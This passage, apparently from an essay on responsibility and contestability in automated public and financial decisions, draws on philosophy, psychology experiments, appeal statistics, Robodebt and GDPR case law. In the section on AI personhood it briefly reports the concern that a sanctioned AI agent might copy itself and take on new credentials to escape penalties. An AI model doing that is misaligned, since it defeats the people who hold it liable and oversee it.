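David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), distinguishes three senses of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses her character, as a petty remark may show that she is petty. She is *answerable* for it if it reflects her judgment about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask why she did this and not something else. She is *accountable*, in a narrower sense than Bovens's, if she showed too little regard for others and it is fitting for them to be angry with her.

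Angela Smith replied in 2012 that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. She argued that to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a request to justify it, and that moral criticism is itself such a request. Her account covers more than deliberate choices. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday did not decide to forget, but the friend can still ask what the lapse reveals about how much that person cares.

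For both philosophers, a person answers for what reflects her own judgment. An officer who reads the file and refuses the claim is answerable for the refusal. A nominal reviewer can answer only for her signature, so her review does not give the claimant someone who can answer for the refusal itself.

An officer who actually judged the claim can explain the decision to the claimant and to a tribunal, which closes the moral accountability gap and much of the public one. If she takes her duties seriously beforehand, she also helps with the active responsibility gap. The culpability gap may stay open, since she may have reasonably relied on a false record. Da Silva points out that an explanation does not obviously help a victim whose complaint is that nobody will make amends.

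Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that a decision-maker should understand the system she uses because the people affected may demand reasons from her. He adds this to the usual argument that she can't be responsible for what she doesn't know. An office that explains its system to auditors but not to claimants therefore still owes the claimants an explanation.

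### Are there too few people to hold responsible, or too many?

Sceptics deny that the gap is new, or that it is a problem. Simpson and Müller (2016), whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept AI if its makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for a learning system. This uncertainty is real, but it is a better reason to write standards of care than to keep human decision-makers.

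Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* occurs when it is hard to find out who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* occurs when the wrong people have control. The distinction is useful in practice because the first problem calls for better records and the second for a change in who may stop or alter the system.

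Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people. He uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would disrespect the family if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. They may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. It applies, regardless of fault, to anyone who causes or contributes to a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against. Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgment that the driver endorses or has reason to revise.

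Kiener argues for the duty by drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians continues after the accident as a duty to do the next best thing, which includes answering the family.

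Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol designed its software, which occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds the car up. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip on wet roads. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused. Both Carol and Dan are answerable, and so are the testers, regulators, interface designers and consultants who made smaller contributions. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer but does not remove it. Victims face a dilemma, because questioning everyone is impractical and singling out a few arbitrarily is unjust.

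An earlier proposal of Kiener's offers a solution. He argued that people who helped to develop or use an AI system can make themselves answerable for harm they did not control simply by declaring that they are, much as people bind themselves by making a promise. They can do this before or after the harm, but a declaration can't make a faultless person deserve blame. Once someone has volunteered, others may question her without unfairly singling her out. Because nobody has to volunteer, an institution that wants to be sure of an answer could make such a declaration a condition of certain posts.

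For the benefits office, that means appointing an official to answer for decisions, without requiring a human to make them. But the lorry driver's short reply would be a poor answer from an official whose system wrongly refuses 4,000 people every year. She would also have to say what she has done since last year's refusals, so she needs the authority to change the system as well as the willingness to speak for it.

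Kiener challenges believers in the gap to explain why anyone would need blame or punishment once there is a fair and workable practice of answering. Defenders of sanctions have four main replies.

### Deterrence, desert, respect and role-reversal

*Deterrence* is the most familiar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always find a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful. But retraining a system can also prevent some of the errors that deterrence is meant to prevent. If the benefits system mishandles claims from people with two jobs, engineers can correct it once for all later claims, whereas reprimanding one officer may have little effect on the rest. Switching the system off also stops its errors without deterring anyone. However, somebody has to notice the fault and want to pay for the repair. A fine gives a private owner that motive if it costs more than the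 repair. A public agency would pay the fine with taxpayers' money, so a threat to its director's job might work better. Deterrence therefore requires a person who has something to lose and can order the repair, which a caseworker usually can't.

*Desert* is the idea that wrongdoers ought to suffer for what they did, whether or not this prevents future harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher predicted that people harmed by robots would want to punish someone but find no proper target, since the robot can't deserve punishment and its makers and owners often won't. Retraining an AI system or switching it off does not punish it, and a fine may fall on an owner who did nothing wrong.

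Even so, the fact that people can deserve sanctions is a weak reason to keep human deciders. The officers in the invented example wrongly refuse 8,000 people a year, some of them no doubt through carelessness that deserves a reprimand. It would be strange to prefer this to 4,000 wrongful refusals that are nobody's fault, just so that some of the victims have someone to resent. An institution that needs a culprit may also blame someone who had little control over the outcome, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

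*Respect* is a reason to have a human decide even when an AI system's decision would be correct. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a person who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for her particular life and tells her so. An AI system can't do this, so its decision would fail her even if every human expert agreed with it. Retraining the system, imposing fines or switching it off doesn't address this complaint, because it isn't about errors. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their capacity for moral judgment.

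The argument is strongest for a judge passing sentence and much weaker for an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year. An officer who clears thirty files a day probably doesn't feel the weight of many of them, and a claimant might think the office would respect her more by getting her claim right. Susienka limits the right to a human decision to some high-stakes cases and wants public deliberation to decide which ones.

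*Role-reversibility* is the idea that those who judge should be liable to judgment themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the argument that humans catch the machine's errors to weaken as technology improves, and they look for a reason for human judgment that would still hold. They suggest, partly as a joke, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could be the one on trial, and in their view this makes the verdict a form of self-rule.

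Role-reversibility is a different demand from sanctionability. Nobody may punish a juror for her verdict, yet she satisfies role-reversibility because the criminal law applies to her too. A court could fine an AI system or order its deletion, but that would not put the system in a claimant's position, because it would never need housing benefit.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the point is to stop people from imposing harsh rules they will never face, it may be enough that the voters and legislators who set the system's rules must live under them. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, reply that role-reversibility makes mercy possible,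 that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. That is plausible if mercy is an attitude that one vulnerable person takes towards another, but less so if it means a lenient outcome in a hard case, which designers could at least try to build in. Human judges also vary in how far they could change places with the people before them, since a judge with a secure salary, for instance, is unlikely to face eviction for unpaid rent.

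### Could the AI system itself pay?

Some scholars would give the AI system something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An AI agent could then be liable for damages without having a vote, and without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's main precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. It also cites the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave-owner set aside for a slave's business and that capped the owner's liability. The modern equivalent would be capital or insurance registered for each agent.

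Leibo and colleagues expect sanctions on AI agents to deter, to satisfy victims who want retribution, to remove faulty agents and to reform the rest. On deterrence, they cite an argument from game theory that the threat of losing property can influence an AI that owns some, as it does companies. This argument assumes that the agent's behaviour responds to the threat. They also recognise that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, like a company that folds to escape its debts and reopens under another name. They therefore suggest registering agents, tying each one to a lasting identity or to a supervisor who accepts a duty to monitor it.

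Leibo and colleagues aim their proposal chiefly at agents without an identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its creator dies. The proposal has attractions for such agents, but a benefits office is identifiable and has a minister responsible for it. If the office's AI system became a legal person, claimants could sue the system, but its only money would come from the office. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Leibo and colleagues observe that owners can already try to escape liability by arguing that they did not foresee what their agent would do, but legislators could remove that defence without making the agent a person.

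Personhood of this kind would supply liability without answerability, since an arrested ship pays the claim but explains nothing to the people it injured.

### Does expecting to answer improve judgment?

Psychologists have tested for decades whether people decide better when they expect to be questioned. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and finds that only some kinds of accountability help. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how they reasoned, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

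It matters a good deal when people learn that they will have to justify a decision. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not show this bias, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did. People who have already committed to a position tend to put their effort into defending it.

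When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it, so having to answer to a manager who openly wants fewer approvals may make a benefits officer's decisions worse. Putting in more effort can also make judgment worse. In 1989 Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant information. Participants who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to both, so the irrelevant details distorted their judgment more.

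Later researchers compared *process accountability*, where people answer for how they decided, with *outcome accountability*, where they answer for the result. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less additional money into a failing product when they expected their decision process to be evaluated than when they expected the outcome to be evaluated. In three studies, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved judgment on tasks where each clue counted separately, but not where the clues interacted.

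In a much longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. The accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters who answered for process, however, shared knowledge that was more useful to other people.

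Unlike forecasters in a tournament, a benefits officer seldom finds out whether she was right, because a person she wrongly refuses may go away. This makes it hard to hold her accountable for outcomes. Her rules are often of the simple kind for which process accountability seems to work, which suggests that her supervisors should question her reasoning in a sample of files rather than give her a target for refusals. These studies also compare people with other people, so they are evidence that the right sort of questioning could reduce the officers' 8,000 errors, but not that it would reduce them to 4,000.

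### Judges who can't be punished

Some of the most powerful human decision-makers face very little risk of punishment. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune from a suit for damages after he approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter. He had held no hearing and appointed no one to represent the girl, but the Court ruled that approving the petition was a judicial act within his jurisdiction. Between 1789 and 2024 the Senate removed only eight federal judges from office. Other American officials have a more limited immunity, which usually protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

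Critics of the accountability argument can fairly ask why an AI judge should be disqualified because it cannot suffer a penalty, when human judges hardly ever suffer one. The usual defence of judicial immunity is that judges who feared lawsuits from the losing side would favour whoever was most likely to sue. On this view, judges decide better when they face less personal risk, which is a problem for anyone who prefers human judges because they can be punished.

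The experiments suggest a better defence, since most of the participants whose judgment improved faced no penalty beyond having to explain themselves. Judges do this regularly, in open court and in written opinions that other judges may criticise. Officials sometimes face harder questioning, as ministers did before the royal commission on Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Immunity therefore weakens the case for sanctionability much more than the case for answerability. Anyone who accepts immune judges has to base their objection to AI judges mainly on reasons, respect or role-reversibility.

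Immunity is also easier to defend when a higher court can correct the judge's mistakes. In *Stump*, no higher court could do so in time, because the girl's family told her that she was having her appendix removed. She learned that she had been sterilized only after she had married and could not conceive.

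## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

The girl in *Stump* could not appeal because nobody told her that a judge had made a decision about her. Most people who lose a benefit or are refused a loan do find out, but they may still be unable to challenge the decision because they don't know the grounds for it, can't see the evidence, or can't reach anyone with the power to change it. Only some of these needs require a human, and a well-run office can meet the rest.

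### A broad and a narrow definition

Some design researchers define contestability as protecting people against fallible, unaccountable and unjust decisions by guaranteeing that humans can intervene. This intervention is part of a procedure that connects the people affected with those who control the system. The researchers' account covers appeals as well as whether the system should be used at all.

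Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly. A decision is contestable if the person affected gets information she can use as a basis for demanding that the office revoke it. Under the *overturn standard*, that information must be enough to reverse the decision. Under the *triggering standard*, which they adopt, it need only show a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin. They use "revoke" to cover several remedies, including a correction, a reconsideration or a fresh run of the same procedure.

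The definition of contestability matters to the accountability argument. Under the broad definition, a system that no human can override is not contestable, but only because the definition requires a human. Someone who thinks a machine could hear appeals would reject that definition. Under the narrow definition, a human may be unnecessary, since an office can rerun a claim without anyone reading it. But the narrow definition omits part of what a claimant needs, because an office could meet it by sending her strong evidence of a mistake while employing nobody to consider that evidence. To get a wrong decision changed, she needs both the information and a procedure that can act on it.

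Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. They point out that giving a human the final say makes a decision harder to contest in one respect, because the claimant has to find out what the human did with the machine's recommendation. The human may have misused a good recommendation or compensated for a bad one. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human to decide mainly so that people can contest the decision.

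Most people outside universities seem to think of contesting a decision as something close to an ordinary appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed the submissions that Australia's government received on a discussion paper about AI ethics. Most submitters treated contesting as something done after a decision, much as it is when a human decides. They wanted notice of the decision, an explanation that could supply grounds for a challenge, and an accessible process. A claimant may never need to use the system itself, and *Designing for Contestation* (2021) also separates appeals from tools that let expert users, such as doctors, question and correct a model.

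### Notice and grounds

A person first needs notice that an office has made a decision and an explanation of how to challenge it. Michigan's MIDAS system failed at this step because its questionnaires went unread. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks for plain-language notice of the right to challenge, an easy way to file, and support for those who need it. None of this requires a human decision-maker, though the support probably requires people.

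Next she needs the grounds, which are the rule the office applied and the facts it relied on. Offices that use machine learning often offer a counterfactual explanation instead, which tells her only what would have changed the result. Huang and Grote argue that this usually serves a different purpose, which the technical literature calls *recourse*. Recourse helps someone get a better result next time and assumes the refusal was right, whereas a person who contests a refusal thinks it was wrong.

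A counterfactual meant for recourse has to mention things a person can change, such as her savings, but one meant for a challenge often depends on things she can't change. Suppose a hiring model rejects Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but the model would also have accepted him if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even though it involves a bigger change by the model's measure. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send him has a strong incentive to send the first.

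A model might treat a woman no worse than a man, and a black applicant no worse than a white one, but still reject a black woman whom it would have accepted if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of traits as well as single traits. Ten yes-or-no traits require 1,023 tests, including the ten for single traits, so sending a person all the results would take a lot of work.

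### Which evidence do explanations leave out?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out where a decision can go wrong. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with characteristics *x* repays, and let *τ* be the lowest probability that the bank will accept. On those characteristics, the correct decision is to lend if

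*p*(*x*) > *τ*

The bank knows neither *p* nor *x* for certain. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and a record of the applicant, *x̃*, so it actually lends if

*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

The refusal may therefore be wrong because the model estimates badly or because the record is false. Even if the estimate and the record are both correct, the refusal may be wrong about the person because *x* leaves out facts that would have changed the decision.

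The usual explanation tools change the applicant's details slightly and record how the model's output differs. Suppose one of them finds that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This looks absurd, and she might think it proves the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if she is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models do, so the refusal may still be right.

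This result is less damaging under the triggering standard. An absurd explanation is a poor reason to reverse a decision, but it might be reason enough to have someone look at the file. A counterfactual about race can be grounds for complaint whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside and identify three kinds of evidence that would show a decision was mistaken by the bank's own standards.

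Equally good models can disagree about the same person. The choice of model depends partly on arbitrary matters, such as the random numbers that start its training, so a developer could have produced many others that were equally good. Suppose a bank trains a hundred such models, and 70 refuse a loan applicant while 30 accept her. At least 30 of the models are wrong about her, since 70 are wrong if she ought to get the loan and 30 are wrong if she ought not to. A model drawn at random from the hundred therefore had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. Few applicants ever learn that the model used to judge them was one of many that disagreed.

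A decision can also rest on false information in the record. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could catch the mistake much more easily by sending her the record and asking whether it is right. If the corrected figures would have got her the mortgage, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without admitting that it doesn't trust its own model.

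A person can also contest a decision by pointing to a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. If software accuses a student of cheating, she may have dated drafts of her essay, but the software has no input for drafts. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan. A hospital's model rates him as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To explain this, he has to know why the model associates vegans with fatigue and how his illness makes him an exception.

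In the invented benefits office, disagreement among models matters mostly when the system estimates something uncertain, such as whether two people live as a couple. Whether someone has lived in the area for six months is a question of fact. Claimants refused on a question like that most need to see the record the office used and have a chance to add to it. Providing both costs the office less than explaining the model.

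The need to assess additional evidence is also the strongest argument for a human reviewer. If the claimant corrects a date, the office can rerun her claim automatically, but if she sends a letter from a landlord who was paid in cash, somebody has to judge whether the letter is genuine and what it proves. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision-makers seldom have a model that can handle any new evidence a person might bring, so the matter often becomes a negotiation.

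A court faced the problem of secret evidence in a case about Houston teachers, which *Designing for Contestation* uses as an example. The school district relied on scores from a private company's software, EVAAS, in deciding which teachers to dismiss. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due-process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district also conceded that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because rerunning the analysis could change every other teacher's score.

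Both 2026 papers propose letting people test the model themselves by submitting altered versions of their details. Huang and Grote want the person affected to choose the questions, so that the office can't pick only harmless ones. They would cap the number of questions, because someone who asked enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They also worry that well-off applicants would be best at using what they learned to game the system.

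A few queries are not much help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, scored badly on personality tests and was rejected for low-skilled jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Huang and Grote suggest that such an applicant might never suspect the test, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of her habits to mention. They would provide case workers who understand the law, the statistics and the earlier disputes. These would be humans who help the claimant but neither make nor review the decision. An office with good case workers and an automated first decision might be easier to challenge than one staffed entirely by officers.

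### The reviewer, the deadline and the remedy

Several laws give people a right to human review (a later section compares how they define it), but an appeal form may promise a human and deliver a reviewer in name only. Abiri wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to whatever they need for a meaningful second look, including material about the model when the reasons for the decision depend on the model. The reviewer also needs to be independent of whoever made the first decision. Abiri would accept an internal unit in a private company if it is structurally separate and people can appeal further to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has made the company more transparent, but the Board is limited by its dependence on Meta for data and for follow-through on its rulings.

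Abiri also asks for short, published deadlines and a rule that silence does not count as a refusal. A tenant who wins her housing benefit nine months after an eviction gets back much less than she lost, so a remedy has to include back payment and sometimes compensation. Who bears the loss in the meantime also matters. If an agency collects an alleged debt while the appeal is pending, a person with no savings may have to drop the appeal.

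*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares four models of a right to contest. They differ in whether the law sets detailed rules or an open standard, and in whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right that the person can win on.

| | Detailed rules | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | US copyright takedowns, with fixed steps for a notice and a counter-notice | The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision |
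| Procedure and a substantive right | US credit-card billing disputes | The EU "right to be forgotten" in search results |

The credit-card model looks the most useful to a benefits claimant. An American cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days does not have to pay it while the bank investigates, and the bank must settle the dispute within two billing cycles. She doesn't need to understand the bank's software, and the delay costs the bank money. Under the GDPR, a claimant may contest the decision, but the regulation gives very little detail about how. An open standard adapts better to unforeseen cases, but it leaves the weaker party to argue about what it means, which is a heavy burden for someone who has just lost her income.

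The last element is correcting whatever rule or fault produced the error. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision by a government system can uncover a systemic error. Abiri proposes publishing a register of appeals with the resulting amendments, and letting people petition for rule changes. Whether an office corrects the underlying fault affects far more people than the quality of its reviewers does.

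### How many errors do appeals correct?

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 4,000 people a year and decides 96,000 claims correctly. Of the people it wrongly refuses, 10 per cent appeal, as do 1 per cent of everyone else. A human reviewer reverses 75 per cent of the wrong decisions appealed and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly decided |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,000 | 96,000 |
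| Appeals | 400 | 960 |
| Decisions reversed | 300 | 48 |
| Errors after appeal | 3,700 | 48 |

The office ends the year with 3,748 errors. The 48 new ones are payments to people who were not entitled to them, and the other 3,700 are people still without money they are owed. The right to appeal has lowered the error rate from 4 per cent to about 3.7 per cent.

The reversal rate depends on who appeals, so it can change even when the system's accuracy doesn't. The reviewer reversed 348 of 1,360 decisions, or about 26 per cent. If 3 per cent of the people whose claims were rightly decided had appealed, the rate would have fallen to about 14 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the machine gets a quarter of its cases wrong, or that only 348 of the office's 100,000 decisions needed changing.

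More appeals would correct more errors in this office than a better reviewer would. A reviewer who caught every error that reached her would correct another 100 refusals. If 20 per cent of the wrongly refused appealed instead of 10, the original reviewer would correct another 300. Notice, grounds and help with filing would therefore do more good than extra skill in the reviewer, as long as the reviewer is reasonably good. If she reversed only a tenth of the wrong decisions she saw, most of the additional appeals would fail.

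Appeals wouldn't make up for the officers' lower accuracy either. The officers wrongly refuse 8,000 people, and with the same reviewer and appeal rates, 7,400 of them would remain without their benefit. About 72 per cent of the 8,000 would have to appeal to bring the office's errors down to the number the AI system leaves after appeals.

Correcting the rule can fix many more errors than individual appeals do. Suppose 1,000 of the system's 4,000 errors have the same cause, such as counting student loans as income. About 100 of the people affected appeal, and 75 win. If nobody asks why, the other 925 stay refused. If someone notices that more than a fifth of the successful appeals concern student loans, the office can correct the fault and rerun the old claims. That would put right all 925, about three times as many wrongful refusals as the year's appeals did. A human has to look for the pattern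 or act on software that finds it, but she need not have decided any of the claims.

### Appeal rates in Medicare and on social media

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Americans' public health cover, and they often require approval before they pay for treatment. The health-policy research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered.

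Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 per cent of the total, and some 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, nearly three million more requests deserved a different answer. But people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked documents. The insurers use both staff and software, including AI, and the figures don't separate the two, so they can't show which makes more mistakes.

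The rates also vary too much between insurers to infer error rates directly from reversals. At Kaiser, people appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals, and 51 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Centene had the second-highest refusal rate and reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires approval for far fewer services, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals of certain medical equipment in 2022 but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26.3 per cent. That is what one would expect if only people with the clearest cases appeal over equipment, though the services also differ in other ways.

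The European Union's Digital Services Act gives social media users two ways to challenge a platform's decision, such as the removal of a post. They can complain to the platform, and they can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, though its rulings don't bind the platform. One such body, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, had decided more than 1,500 disputes by September 2025, over three-quarters of them against the platform. That figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform never supplied the post, so it partly measures how well platforms cooperate. Platforms make billions of such decisions a year, and the cases that reach an outside body are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

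### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had an appeal process with competent human reviewers, who told the government early on that its method was unlawful, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterward.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Centrelink, the agency that pays them, receives annual income figures from the tax office. From 2015, first in a pilot and then nationally, Centrelink's system divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits from January to June. The system would spread her wages over the whole year, treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim, and calculate a debt.

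Officers had previously checked such mismatches and could ask employers for the real figures. Under the new scheme, Centrelink told recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, Centrelink usually used the average. It passed some debts to private collectors and took others out of tax refunds. Two mothers later told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

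In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average could not establish a debt. Centrelink had to prove the debt, and the person did not have to disprove it. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. Each ruling cancelled or sent back one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, and they did not bind the department in other cases. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher division, which did publish its reasons, but it let the rulings stand and went on averaging.

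At first, lawsuits were no more effective. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Centrelink recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department could give in to the few who fought and still collect from most people. Ministers stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after a second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued and the government's own Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful. Days later the government conceded Amato's case. It had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people.

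Involving a person in each decision might have prevented some of this, because an officer looking at payslips would have seen that the average was wrong. But an officer who merely applied the department's instructions would have produced the same debts more slowly. An official should also have had a duty either to appeal against the 2017 rulings or to apply them to everybody else. Nobody had that duty, or at least nobody acted on it.

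The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the cabinet proposal omitted the warning. It also found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding. The Commission recommended that the tribunal publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions, so that rulings like Carney's would be known beyond the claimant and the department.

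Consequences for officials came late and were mostly mild. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department that operated the scheme, resigned from the public service in July 2023, shortly after the government suspended her without pay from a later job. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner announced that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor Renée Leon, had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. Current officials faced penalties such as demotions, fines and reprimands, but the commissioner could not penalise those who had left. In June 2024 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It announced in February 2025 that it would investigate them, after its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision.

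The recipients did better acting together than appealing one at a time. The government began refunding the money in 2020, and that November it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that prompted the claimants to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

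## How the law defines the human who must decide or review

The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt could cancel one person's debt, but they couldn't stop the department from raising other debts in the same way. Most laws on automated decisions also give a person power over one case at a time. These laws differ on whether that person acts before the decision takes effect or only after a complaint, and on what they must know for their involvement to count.

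Legislators have tried four designs. The GDPR bans solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The United Kingdom and Colorado allow automation but offer human review on request. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, adds a right to an explanation. Arizona and California reserve health insurers' refusals on medical grounds for a qualified professional.

### The European ban and its exceptions

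The ban in Article 22 of the GDPR is broad. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the word "decision" can cover many kinds of act, provided they have legal or similarly significant effects for a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the article leaves the safeguards to the legislature, but the court held that they must include the same three rights. The human who intervenes may be an employee of the organisation.

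Although Article 22 uses the word "right", the court reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so it helps even people who have never heard of it. Dutch survey research found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

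Under the GDPR, a human must therefore make the decision by default, or be available to review it where an exception applies. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most to a benefits office. A legislature could allow the hypothetical office's system to decide all 100,000 claims, provided that claimants could have a person review the decision.

Article 22 does not define how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority proposed a similar test in March 2025, under which human assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when the case calls for it.

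### When a score counts as the decision

Lawyers usually call *OQ v Land Hessen* the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase what she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

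The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a "determining role", producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not give her one, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

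This is one legal answer to the problem of many hands, because it places the duty on the organisation that holds the information. It also means that having a loan officer at the end of the process doesn't take it outside Article 22 if she nearly always follows the score.

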